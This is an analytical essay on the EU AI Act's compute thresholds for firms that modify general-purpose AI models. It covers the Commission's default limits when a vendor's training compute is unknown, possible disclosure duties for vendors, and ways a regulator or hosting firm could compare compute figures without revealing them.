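Suppose Cursor had added the same 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to a closed model instead. Cursor would still know F, which alone is above 10^25, so the total would exceed the systemic-risk threshold whatever the value of B. But Cursor would normally be the provider only if B was below 5.3 × 10^25, and it would have no reliable way to check whether it was.

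Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25. The case is too close for either estimate to settle whether Cursor would be the provider of a modified version of the model. Epoch AI labels the Sonnet 4 figure speculative, and the GPT-4.5 figure seems too low given OpenAI's machines. If both figures were correct, Cursor would be the provider of a modified Sonnet 4 but not of a modified GPT-4.5.

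Outsiders would know even less than Cursor. The vice-president could say how much of Composer 2's compute came from the base because Moonshot had published enough for Cursor to estimate it. If the base had been Sonnet 4, whose training compute can be estimated only to within a factor of 31 in either direction, Cursor's share of the total could have been anything from about 1% to 92%.

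## The default threshold when the vendor's figure is unknown

When a company modifies a model and can find no usable estimate of the base compute, B, the European Commission's rule replaces one third of B with a fixed figure, the default threshold. Suppose Cursor had trained a closed model with the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP it apparently put into Composer 2, and had no such estimate. Cursor's own compute, F, is above both possible values of the default, so Cursor would normally be the provider of the modified model, whatever B was.

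The European Commission's default applies only if the firm can't be expected to know B, for example because the vendor hasn't communicated it, and can't estimate it either. The limit is then one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the base model is a systemic-risk model, and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

The Commission took both figures from the existing thresholds for general-purpose and systemic-risk models. Using the default therefore means assuming that the base model is the smallest that would normally belong to its class.

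### How far the default is from the real limit

If T is the class threshold behind the default (10^23 or 10^25), the two limits compare as follows:

real limit / default = (B / 3) / (T / 3) = B / T

The default is too strict by a factor of B / T when B is larger than T, and too lenient when B is smaller.

| Base model | B | Limit if the firm knows B | Default if it doesn't | Effect of not knowing |
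|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, below the general-purpose indicator | 6 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.7 times looser |
| Kimi K2.5, if Moonshot had published nothing | 5.9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 59 times stricter |
| Large model without systemic risk | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 times stricter |
| Model just inside the systemic-risk class | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 times stricter |
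| Very large systemic-risk model | 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times stricter |
| Smaller model that the Commission has designated as systemic-risk | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 times looser |

The mismatch is especially odd around 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the default is about a hundred times below the real limit. With 2% more training compute, the model would be in the systemic-risk class and the default would almost equal the real limit. A firm that can't find out B can therefore use about a hundred times more compute to modify a model in the riskier class before reaching the default.

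A change of class can have the same effect. If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26, as some experts and governments might like, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would normally leave the class. The default for its customers would then fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, although customers who exceeded it would have lighter duties. The default would also fall if a vendor persuaded the Commission that its model wasn't among the most advanced.

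The default is looser than the real limit in only two cases. The first is a base model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Not much is at stake here, because the base usually isn't a general-purpose model, and the modified version normally won't be one either unless the total compute passes 10^23. If a firm stays under the default, the total can pass 10^23 only when the base model's compute, B, is between about 6.7 × 10^22 and 10^23. The second case, where the stakes are much higher, is a model that the Commission has designated as systemic-risk even though its compute is below 10^25.

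Some guides present the default figures as the main rule. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu puts the limit at a third of the original model's compute, then states this as a third of 10^23 for one class of model and a third of 10^25 for the other. A firm that followed the overview would use 3.3 × 10^22 even for an open-weight model whose training compute it could calculate. If it were building on Kimi K2.5, it would consider itself a provider once it had used a fifty-ninth of the compute that the real limit allows.

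### What it costs to reach the default

Under the Commission's assumptions for an H100 chip, the lower default equals about 19,000 GPU-hours and the higher one about 1.9 million. The 56 chips in the Nova Lite job could reach the lower figure in two weeks but would need nearly four years to reach the higher one.

At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, the compute for a training run at the lower default threshold costs about $23,000, and at the higher one about $2.3 million. Those prices equal roughly $1.25 per GPU-hour under the Commission's assumptions, and many firms may pay more. A firm paying $4 per GPU-hour would spend about $75,000 at the lower threshold or $7.5 million at the higher one.

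The real limits are much more expensive to reach than the defaults. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a firm modifying the 9 × 10^24 model could spend about $2.1 million before it passed one third of B. If the vendor keeps B secret and nobody can estimate it, the firm passes the default after spending $23,000. For the 3 × 10^26 model, using the default lowers the amount from about $70 million to $2.3 million.

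### Certainty, caution and the number of firms affected

The best argument for the default is that a firm can apply it without the vendor's help. The firm can plan a training run, calculate F and compare the result with a published figure before spending anything. Without a default, a firm that couldn't estimate B would have no limit.

However, the firm gets this certainty only after establishing that it "cannot" estimate B, and that condition is vague. Suppose two firms build on the same closed model without systemic risk, and the best outside estimate of B is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, accurate to within a factor of three. One firm could justify accepting the estimate and using a limit of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while the other could justify rejecting the estimate as too rough and using the default, which is 60 times lower.

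The Commission also doesn't explain what happens if the vendor publishes B later. A firm that became a provider under the default might then turn out to have been far below the real limit. It would presumably want to drop its duties, but the default was the correct limit when it put the model on the market.

One could also defend the default as cautious. Apart from the two looser cases, it may make a firm a provider unnecessarily, but it can't exempt a firm that should be one. For a base model without systemic risk, an unnecessary classification usually does little harm because the new provider's duties are fairly light. It would matter more for a firm that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the 3 × 10^26 model, because the firm would have all the systemic-risk duties even though its training is only 1.3% of B.

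It is hard to say whether that is excessive. The Commission justifies these duties on the grounds that the vendor can't foresee how the modification will change the model's risks, which is less plausible at 1.3% than at a third. But a small share of compute can still matter a great deal, as it apparently did for OpenAI's o1. For reasoning training, the default may happen to be closer to the right level than the real limit is.

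The default also treats large and small models unequally, which is the problem that led the Commission to prefer a relative test. A firm can train a dense 8-billion-parameter model on about 690 billion tokens before it uses 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but a 400-billion-parameter model reaches that figure after 14 billion tokens. The lower default is in effect the fixed threshold from the Commission's 2025 draft, set ten times higher.

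Another defence is that few firms will be affected, but the European Commission's prediction to that effect was about a threshold of one third of B and doesn't carry over to a default that can be 90 times lower. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, acknowledges that the one-third test is difficult to apply when the original compute is unknown, and notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to meet it. The Commission's assurance to developers that a "high threshold" will spare most of them also refers to one third of B.

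Most ordinary fine-tuning stays below even the lower default. Training a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of that default. A firm would need to train the same model on about 79 billion tokens to reach it. Firms could use that many if they continue a model's pre-training on a large specialist dataset or do a lot of reinforcement learning. Many companies could afford a budget of $23,000 or even $75,000.

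Firms also have many models to build on. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Some of these have public training details, so the default wouldn't apply to them. A firm can't always avoid the issue by keeping its modified model in-house, because the European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a service to others.

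### Who bears the cost of the vendor's silence

A default can encourage disclosure if it is unfavourable to the party that has the information. The Commission's default usually disadvantages the vendor's customers instead. Amazon, for example, knows how much compute it used to train Nova, but if it doesn't disclose the figure, the stricter limit applies to its customers while its own duties stay the same.

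A vendor might gain a little from keeping its training compute confidential. A customer that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must assess and reduce that model's risks. The vendor remains responsible for the original, but it has a stronger argument that the customer is responsible for the modified version.

Still, vendors have some reason to disclose B. Amazon makes money when customers train Nova models, and a customer planning to use 10^24 FLOP might prefer a base model with a known B of 9 × 10^24, because the customer's compute would then be well below the limit. A vendor could advertise this. I doubt the incentive is strong, since few customers would benefit and, for models without systemic risk, they would avoid only fairly light duties. It could be stronger for systemic-risk models, where knowing B might let a customer avoid the full set of duties.

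When the default is stricter, the customer has a reason to look for evidence about B, because any credible sign that B is more than three times F would put F below the real limit. The customer also has a reason to estimate B on the high side, because a higher B raises the limit and the Commission may have no cause to check the figure unless it investigates.

The customer's incentive reverses when the default threshold is looser than the one based on B. The Commission has designated one model in the table as systemic-risk despite a B of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP has used two thirds of B. If it knows this, it normally becomes a provider with all the systemic-risk duties. If it doesn't know B and can't estimate it, its added compute is below the default of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the customer normally has no provider's duties. The vendor may want to keep B secret, and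 in this case the customer would also prefer not to know it.

The Commission could reject an arrangement like that, because a customer that asked its vendor not to reveal B might reasonably "be expected to know" it. But the Commission's example of a firm that can't be expected to know is one whose vendor hasn't told it the figure, and it would be hard to show that a customer had deliberately avoided asking.

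Cases like this depend on the European Commission designating models trained with relatively little compute. It has some reason to do so, because developers are learning to build more capable models with the same compute. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in its designation decisions, and neither depends directly on training compute.

### Finding out the base model's class

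Under the default, the firm doesn't need to know the base model's training compute (B), but it still has to know whether the base is a systemic-risk model. The two possible limits differ by a factor of 100, and the Commission doesn't say which one applies when the firm doesn't know.

If Nova Lite doesn't pose systemic risk, only the compute that updates the weights counts, and a customer would reach the default after about 73 of the seven-server jobs in succession. If it does, the wider cumulative count applies, but the customer could still run about 2,100 jobs before reaching the default.

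A firm that adds between 3.3 × 10^22 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP becomes a provider under the default if the base model is in the ordinary class, but not if the base model poses systemic risk. If the firm doesn't know the class, assuming the lower limit is safer, because at worst it would prepare some documentation it didn't need. Above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the firm is a provider in either case, and the base model's class determines how much the firm has to do.

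EU law provides for a public source of this information. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement in August, mentions a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content but no list of systemic-risk models.

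The AI Office evidently has at least a working view of which providers have systemic-risk models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026 and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions. But it hasn't been forthcoming about particular models. Citing the German news site heise, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September the Commission wouldn't even say which versions of AI companies' models were available in the EU.

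Protecting trade secrets seems a weak reason not to publish the list. Competitors would learn little more from a model's listing than that it probably took over 10^25 FLOP to train. They couldn't be sure even of that, because the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

A list of names might not be enough, though. The European Commission treats every version a vendor develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the vendor sells it under a new name. It adds that people may need non-public technical details to tell whether a release counts as a new model. A customer tuning a small, cheap version of a listed model might not know whether it came from the same pre-training run. The list would have to link each model to the names customers buy it under.

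Until then, a firm must rely on indirect evidence. If the vendor has published a report under California's SB 53 for a model it trained itself, the model presumably took more than 10^26 operations to train and is in the EU's systemic-risk class. If the vendor claims the open-source exemption for a model, it evidently believes the model is not in that class. A vendor's signature on the safety chapter of the EU's code is less useful, because a company signs for itself, not for a particular model, and may sell models of both classes. The simplest solution would be for vendors to tell their customers the class, which they could do without revealing B.

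### No default for the 10^25 test

The Commission's default replaces only the limit in the one-third test. A firm that becomes the provider of a modified model must still work out whether the model's cumulative compute, roughly B + F, exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the base is a systemic-risk model, in which case the law presumes that the modified model is one too. If the base model is in the ordinary class and the firm doesn't know B, the guidelines provide no substitute figure for this calculation.

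Using the 10^23 FLOP behind the default as B in the cumulative test as well would be consistent but careless. A low B is cautious in the one-third test because it makes that test stricter, but it makes the cumulative test more lenient. With B set at 10^23, a firm could add 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP before its calculated total reached the threshold, even if the vendor had used 9 × 10^24.

Assuming instead that B is just under 10^25 would be just as hard to defend, because almost every firm that became a provider under the lower default would then have to treat its model as posing systemic risk.

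This gap matters more because the default removes a protection that the real one-third test gives firms. A firm that knows B can become the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP only if it adds more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, unless the base is already a systemic-risk model. Under the default, a firm could become the provider of such a model by adding far less. Suppose a vendor has used 9.97 × 10^24 FLOP and a firm that doesn't know this figure adds 5 × 10^22, which costs about $35,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The firm is above the default threshold, so it is normally a provider. The total is 1.002 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that its model poses systemic risk. If the firm had known B, it would have been far below the one-third limit.

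Such a case requires an unusually high value of B. If B were equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between 10^23 and 10^25, a firm that added 10^24 FLOP would have about a 2% chance of a total above 10^25, and a firm that added 5 × 10^24 would have a 15% chance.

In the earlier example of a firm that adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a closed model, the default determines whether the firm is a provider but not always which duties it has. Suppose the Commission accepts that the firm's range for B, 6 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, is too imprecise to count as an estimate. If the firm learns that the base is a systemic-risk model, F is below the default of 3.3 × 10^24 and the firm normally isn't a provider. If it learns that the base is in the ordinary class, it is a provider, with the light duties if B is below 7 × 10^24 and the full set if B is above.

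The default does have one good effect in this example. If B is 9.5 × 10^24, the real one-third test normally leaves nobody responsible for the modified model's systemic risk, while the default makes the firm responsible. But the firm won't know that its responsibility includes systemic risk unless it can find out more about B.

Guessing wrongly could be expensive. Under a literal reading of Article 52, the two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before the firm realises that its total has passed 10^25. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model, and the provider's duties then date from when the model met the condition. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a small company the ceiling is €15 million. The Commission would probably be lenient with a firm that had made an honest estimate,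 but it doesn't promise this in the guidelines.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* both introduce the fixed figures as substitutes for the one-third limit, which is consistent with this reading of the default. This is only weak support, because both firms closely follow the Commission's wording, and the conclusion that the cumulative test has no default is still inferred from that wording. The Commission could settle the matter by adding a sentence to its guidelines. Until then, a new provider could estimate the total compute as well as it can and record the uncertainty.

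## What a vendor could be required to tell its customers

A firm needs the default threshold only because its vendor can withhold B, the compute used to train the base model. Legislators could instead require the vendor to tell its customers something about B. A statement vaguer than the full figure would often be enough, because a customer mainly needs to know whether its own training takes it over a legal limit.

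A closed model that took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the sample figure in the *Model Documentation Form* that vendors prepare for regulators, is in the EU's systemic-risk class. A customer that trains it further normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with the full set of duties, if the customer's own training compute is more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP, one third of the original amount. Under a cumulative test with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, such as South Korea's, the modified model exceeds the threshold once the customer's compute passes 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

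The table shows what the customer could work out from six kinds of disclosure, and what a rival could learn about B.

| The vendor discloses | One third of B could be | F that takes the total past 10^26 | What a rival learns about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure, publicly | 8 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| The figure, in confidence | 8 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^25 | Nothing, unless the customer is a rival or the figure leaks |
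| Its order of magnitude, 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 | Anything up to 9 × 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| A range, 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 |
| A rounded-down allowance for F, 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Only that compute puts the model in the systemic-risk class | More than 3.3 × 10^24 | Unknown; B alone may be past it | More than 10^25 |

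All six also determine the result of the EU's cumulative test for this model, because B alone is above 10^25. The last four rows are analysis, not published proposals, although the Form already uses rounding and ranges for other readers and quantities.

### The full figure, in public or in confidence

If the vendor publishes a figure, almost every customer can settle both tests. With rounding to two significant figures, B could be anywhere from 2.35 × 10^25 to 2.45 × 10^25, which moves the one-third limit by only about 2% either way. But rivals can also use the figure to estimate the vendor's training data and efficiency.

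*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers produce an itemised account that an auditor can check, much as companies do for their finances. But the account is intended for government oversight offices, and a customer comparing F with B does not need most of the items.

The vendor could instead give each customer the exact figure under a confidentiality agreement. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) recommends this approach for sensitive information that makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, need from their suppliers. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. The paper suggests publishing more general information, such as what a component is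 for. Its examples of sensitive information are performance figures and test procedures, and don't include training compute.

A compute figure is harder to keep confidential in a longer supply chain. Suppose the customer adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP and supplies the modified model to another developer. That developer needs the new total, 2.7 × 10^25, but if it also knows how much the customer added, it can subtract and find B. Schnurr suggests that information should pass along existing contracts, with each supplier getting what it needs from its own supplier. For training compute, the vendor's agreement would have to let the customer pass the figure on. It would also have to let the customer give the figure to the AI Office, since a new provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and explain its compute estimate.

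Confidentiality agreements are also no use for a model that anyone can download, because the vendor doesn't know who its customers are.

### Rounded figures and ranges

The Form has vendors report B to national authorities as an order of magnitude. If customers received the same figure, such as "about 10^25", they would know the one-third limit only to within a factor of ten. A firm that adds less than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is under the limit, and one that adds more than 3.3 × 10^25 is over it. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, a firm spending between about $2.3 million and $23 million on training couldn't tell whether it had exceeded the limit.

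A cautious firm gains nothing from this disclosure, because it would use the bottom of the range, which gives a limit of 3.3 × 10^24, the same as the default for a systemic-risk model. A bolder firm might take the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2 × 10^25, and conclude that it could add 10^25. If it did, it would unknowingly exceed the real limit of 8 × 10^24. The order of magnitude is more useful for models in the ordinary class. If the vendor reports 10^24, a cautious firm's limit is 3.3 × 10^23, ten times the default.

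The Form also doesn't explain how to round. A vendor that used 7 × 10^24 FLOP could report 10^24 by rounding down or 10^25 by rounding to the nearest power of ten. A customer who saw 10^25 could easily mistake the model for one in the systemic-risk class.

Ranges can be narrower. The Form already sorts models into eight ranges by number of parameters. A similar scale for compute could have steps at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times each power of ten. The model in the example would fall between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. A cautious customer would take 6.7 × 10^24 as its limit, which is twice the default and 83% of what the law actually allows. Since 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 are steps on this scale, the range would also show which side of those thresholds B is on.

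The ranges would have to be the same for everyone. If a vendor could choose its own, it might tell one customer that B is between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 and another that it is between 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25. Anyone who saw both ranges would know that B is between 2 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25.

### An allowance for the customer's own training

The customer only wants to know how much training it can do, so the vendor could divide B by three itself and announce the result. But if the announced allowance is exact, anyone can multiply it by three to recover B. Rounding it down to one significant figure hardly helps, since an announced allowance of 8 × 10^24 would still show that B was between 2.4 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^25.

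Rounding down to the nearest 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten gives an allowance of 5 × 10^24. A customer that adds no more than this is certainly below a third of B. The vendor must round down, because with an allowance of 10^25, a customer that added 9 × 10^24 would wrongly conclude that it was below a third of B.

A rival who knows the rounding rule can work out that B is between 1.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, a factor of two. The allowance can fall short of the customer's real limit by the same factor, so a vendor that wants to hide more about B has to give the customer a smaller allowance. In this example the customer loses 3 × 10^24 FLOP of permitted training, worth about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the law let vendors round down as far as they liked, a vendor could offer an allowance of 10^24, which is less than the customer would get by default if the vendor disclosed nothing.

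An allowance based on one third of B isn't enough for the cumulative test when the base model is below the threshold. Suppose B is 6 × 10^24. The customer becomes a provider if it adds more than 2 × 10^24, and its model passes 10^25 if it adds more than 4 × 10^24. The vendor could publish an allowance for each test, and after rounding down, both would be 2 × 10^24. But publishing both would reveal more about B than publishing one. From the one-third allowance and the model's class, a rival could tell only that B was between 6 × 10^24 and 10^25. The second allowance would lower the upper limit to 8 × 10^24.

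### Only the model's class

At a minimum, a vendor could usefully disclose whether its model is in the systemic-risk class. This would take no new work, because vendors control their own computing resources and know whether they have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, as Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. Teichmann uses this to explain why the extra safety duties fall on vendors, but it is an equally good reason to expect them to tell their customers.

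The model's class determines which default applies. The vendor should also say whether the model is in the systemic-risk class because of its compute, since the customer can be sure that one third of B is more than 3.3 × 10^24 only if the vendor confirms this.

A customer that adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP to the example model would still not know its regulatory status. A customer that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model in the ordinary class would also not know its status under either of the EU's tests.

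### What a usable statement contains

A compute figure can mislead a customer who doesn't know what the vendor counted. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. By their account, those costs left out the training of a stronger model that DeepSeek had distilled from to improve V3. In the EU, a systemic-risk model's compute total should include the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a vendor left out 3 × 10^24 FLOP of such compute, it would report 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^25, and the customer's apparent limit would fall from 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24.

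The vendor therefore has to name its counting rule, and the customer has to count F the same way. The Form has a field for how the vendor measured its compute, but only regulators see it.

The statement also has to identify the weights it covers. Schnurr recommends that suppliers always specify the version when they publish information about a component that changes over time. The Form has a date, a document version number and a list of the model's public versions, so vendors already keep most of this information. It also has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, which is a short code computed from a file. If the file changes, so does the hash. Vendors give the hash to regulators but not to customers. For downloadable models, a hash published beside the compute statement would show exactly which file the statement covers.

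Inherited compute needs a separate line because the Form shows customers which earlier models a vendor built on, but not how much compute those models took. For example, based on Cursor's account of its share, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, of which 1.8 × 10^25 was Cursor's own. If Cursor offered the model to other developers and reported only its own compute, they would calculate a limit of 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^24.

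The vendor should subtract its possible error before it rounds. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a reported B of 2.4 × 10^25 could really be as low as 1.7 × 10^25, which would make the limit 5.6 × 10^24. An allowance of 5 × 10^24 would still be safe, but 8 × 10^24 would be too high. The Commission's stricter 2025 draft presumed an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%. Casper and colleagues want regulators or standards bodies to publish guidance on tolerable errors. The vendor's margin covers only the vendor's figure, so a customer that isn't sure of F needs a margin of its own.

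The most contentious requirement would probably be to update the statement when the vendor trains the model further. In the same draft, the Commission expected vendors to update their documentation whenever they made a different version available. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the consultation on that draft, asked for updates only when a vendor produces a distinct new model. It argued that requiring an update after every minor fine-tune could discourage safety improvements and expose "highly sensitive data".

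This is a reasonable objection to updating exact figures. If a vendor's published total rose from 2.4 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 between two versions, rivals would know how much compute it had used to improve the model. A rounded allowance mostly avoids this. In the example, the allowance would stay at 5 × 10^24 until B reached 3 × 10^25, so the vendor could use another 6 × 10^24 FLOP for training without changing it.

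An outdated allowance is still safe for the one-third test, because further training only raises the real limit. An outdated class is more dangerous. If a vendor continues training a model from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP without telling anyone, customers who modify the new version won't know they are building on a systemic-risk model. The vendor should also keep its old statements available, because some customers will still be using the old weights.

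A complete statement could be quite short. For the model in the example, the vendor might state that a customer starting from the weights released on a given date can add 5 × 10^24 FLOP without exceeding a third of B. The vendor would also state that this figure uses the EU's cumulative count, includes inherited compute and allows for a 30% error by the vendor, and that the model's compute puts it in the systemic-risk class.

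### Who has asked for what

*Key concerns*, a response to the Commission's consultation, notes that modifiers "may not have the basis to know" the base model's compute and says the figure could be highly sensitive. It proposes dropping the cumulative test for modified models, but doesn't suggest telling modifiers the figure. It raises the concern that, under that test, a small firm could become responsible for a systemic-risk model by making a tiny change to a model just below 10^25 FLOP.

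Some customers also wanted to avoid the calculation. AFME represents banks and other financial firms in Europe, many of which adapt other companies' models. In its *Consultation Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general purpose AI rules in the AI Act*, AFME's members asked the Commission to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary part of using a model. A firm that could fine-tune without risk of becoming a provider would not need B.

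Under the draft, a firm that modified an ordinary model would have had to add its own compute to the vendor's only if it knew the vendor's figure, B, or could reasonably be expected to know it. A vendor that disclosed B could therefore have brought a customer under the systemic-risk rules, which gave customers a reason not to want the figure.

EU legislators have since come closer to a disclosure duty, but only for high-risk systems. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* (2026) a provisional agreement among European Parliament officials that would have extended duties to cooperate to vendors of general-purpose models and made breaches punishable. The text that Parliament adopted in June, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026),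 adds AI models to the list of components whose suppliers must have a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information the maker needs "to fully comply with the obligations set out in this Regulation".

The text doesn't mention training compute, but a firm that fine-tunes a model for a use such as recruitment could cite the text to ask for B. The AI Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to state the computational resources used to develop and train the system. Schnurr lists technical documentation among the duties that makers may need their suppliers' help to meet. The firm could also argue that "the obligations set out in this Regulation" include any it has as the provider of the modified model.

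The vendor could answer both arguments. It could say that the system's documentation need cover only the firm's own training. It could also cite Schnurr's reading of the provision, under which a supplier must provide only what the maker needs for a specific duty relating to the high-risk system. A firm's duties as the provider of a general-purpose model don't fit that description. Even if the firm won, the result would help a company like Cursor only if its product counted as high-risk. The rules on high-risk systems also don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

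Academic proposals mostly concern how information reaches customers. Schnurr wants the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms that classify information by how suppliers should share it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a new database of general-purpose models and modifications, and joint testing of the base and modified versions. The database would be a natural place to publish each model's class and allowance, particularly for open-weight models, whose users may have no contract with the vendor.

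Contracts can achieve some of this without legislation, but legal advice to vendors tends to focus on protecting them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) advises vendors to consider adding licence obligations that cover modifications, for instance to reveal performance information. These would mainly help the vendor learn what its customers had done. A customer with enough bargaining power could instead ask for a clause in which the vendor states the allowance for the weights it delivers, guarantees that the allowance is correct and promises to report any change of class. The customer would also want permission to show the allowance to regulators and later modifiers.

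### Objections to a disclosure duty

Most vendors should have little extra work to do, because they already have to document B for regulators. Exempt open-source vendors may never have calculated it, but those that know their parameter and token counts can often estimate it well with a single multiplication. A volunteer project that merged several community models may not know how much training went into them. Casper and colleagues say that poor records often make it impossible to find precise compute figures for open models and datasets. The law could let such vendors publish their token counts instead, or say that they don't know.

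Answering customers individually could cost more than calculating the figure. Schnurr warns that suppliers with many customers could receive many speculative requests, which would also delay the legitimate ones. A vendor can avoid this by publishing one statement for everybody. Hacker and Holweg argue that, for safety duties, it is cheaper for one company to act at the source than for a thousand to act downstream. The same is true of compute, since otherwise every customer has to estimate B itself.

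A foreign vendor might react by withdrawing its fine-tuning service, or its models, from the EU. Schnurr considers a similar risk for high-risk systems, where suppliers may hold back products if duties to share information seem uncertain or excessive. The risk depends on what the vendor has to reveal. Few vendors would leave a large market to avoid confirming a class that the Commission is supposed to publish anyway. Having to disclose an exact figure that rivals could use is more likely to drive some away.

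Vendors that run their own fine-tuning services also have the less drastic option of capping each customer's training safely below one third of B, so that the customer would never need the figure. The Digital Omnibus text allows something comparable for high-risk systems. A vendor that clearly specifies that customers may not turn its AI system into a high-risk one doesn't have to help a customer that does so anyway.

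A cap can't be enforced on weights that people have downloaded, and a vendor with no business in the EU may ignore a disclosure duty. Customers of those vendors would still have to rely on estimates or the default.

The objection that customers can't check what vendors tell them is harder to answer. A vendor that sells fine-tuning has a reason to overstate its allowance, but the customer acquires a provider's duties if the allowance is too high. With an open-weight model, the customer can at least compare the vendor's statement with the parameter count and any published token count. With a closed model, it has only outside estimates, which might reveal a tenfold exaggeration but not a doubling.

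A contractual guarantee would let the customer claim damages, but it wouldn't remove the customer's duties under the AI Act. Legislators could protect customers that rely in good faith on a vendor's written statement, and fine vendors whose statements are false. To enforce such a rule, someone would have to check the statement against the vendor's records, which the customer can't see.

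## Regulators and hosting firms as go-betweens

A customer that can't check its vendor's compute figure may not need to see it if a go-between can compare it with the customer's own. The go-between would need the vendor's training compute, B, and the customer's added compute, F, but would tell the customer only whether F is more than a third of B. The EU's AI Office could do this because it can demand B from vendors. A vendor that runs the customer's training job could also do it, since it can measure F.

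### Above or below

In the simplest version, the customer reports F to the regulator, and the regulator replies "above" or "below". Suppose the vendor used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is 8 × 10^24. A customer that reports 3 × 10^24 hears "below" and learns only that B is at least 9 × 10^24.

An honest customer has one value of F and needs one reply, but a rival could make up values and use the replies to search for B. If the rival already believes that B is between 10^25 and 10^26, it can ask each time about a value near the middle of the remaining range (on a logarithmic scale):

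| F the rival reports | Reply | B must be between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^25 | Above | 1.00 × 10^25 and 3.15 × 10^25 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | Below | 1.77 × 10^25 and 3.15 × 10^25 |
| 7.9 × 10^24 | Below | 2.37 × 10^25 and 3.15 × 10^25 |
| 9.1 × 10^24 | Above | 2.37 × 10^25 and 2.73 × 10^25 |

After four replies the rival knows B to within about 7%, and six more would reduce the error to about 0.1%. Even if its first estimate could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, it would need only two extra replies to reach the accuracy shown in the table.

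The regulator could allow each firm one reply per model, but four firms that shared their replies would learn as much as one firm with four. It could also ask for proof that the training is real, such as a contract for renting chips. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the training in the first row of the table would cost about $7 million, so this requirement would make guessing expensive. But an honest firm would like an answer before committing that much money.

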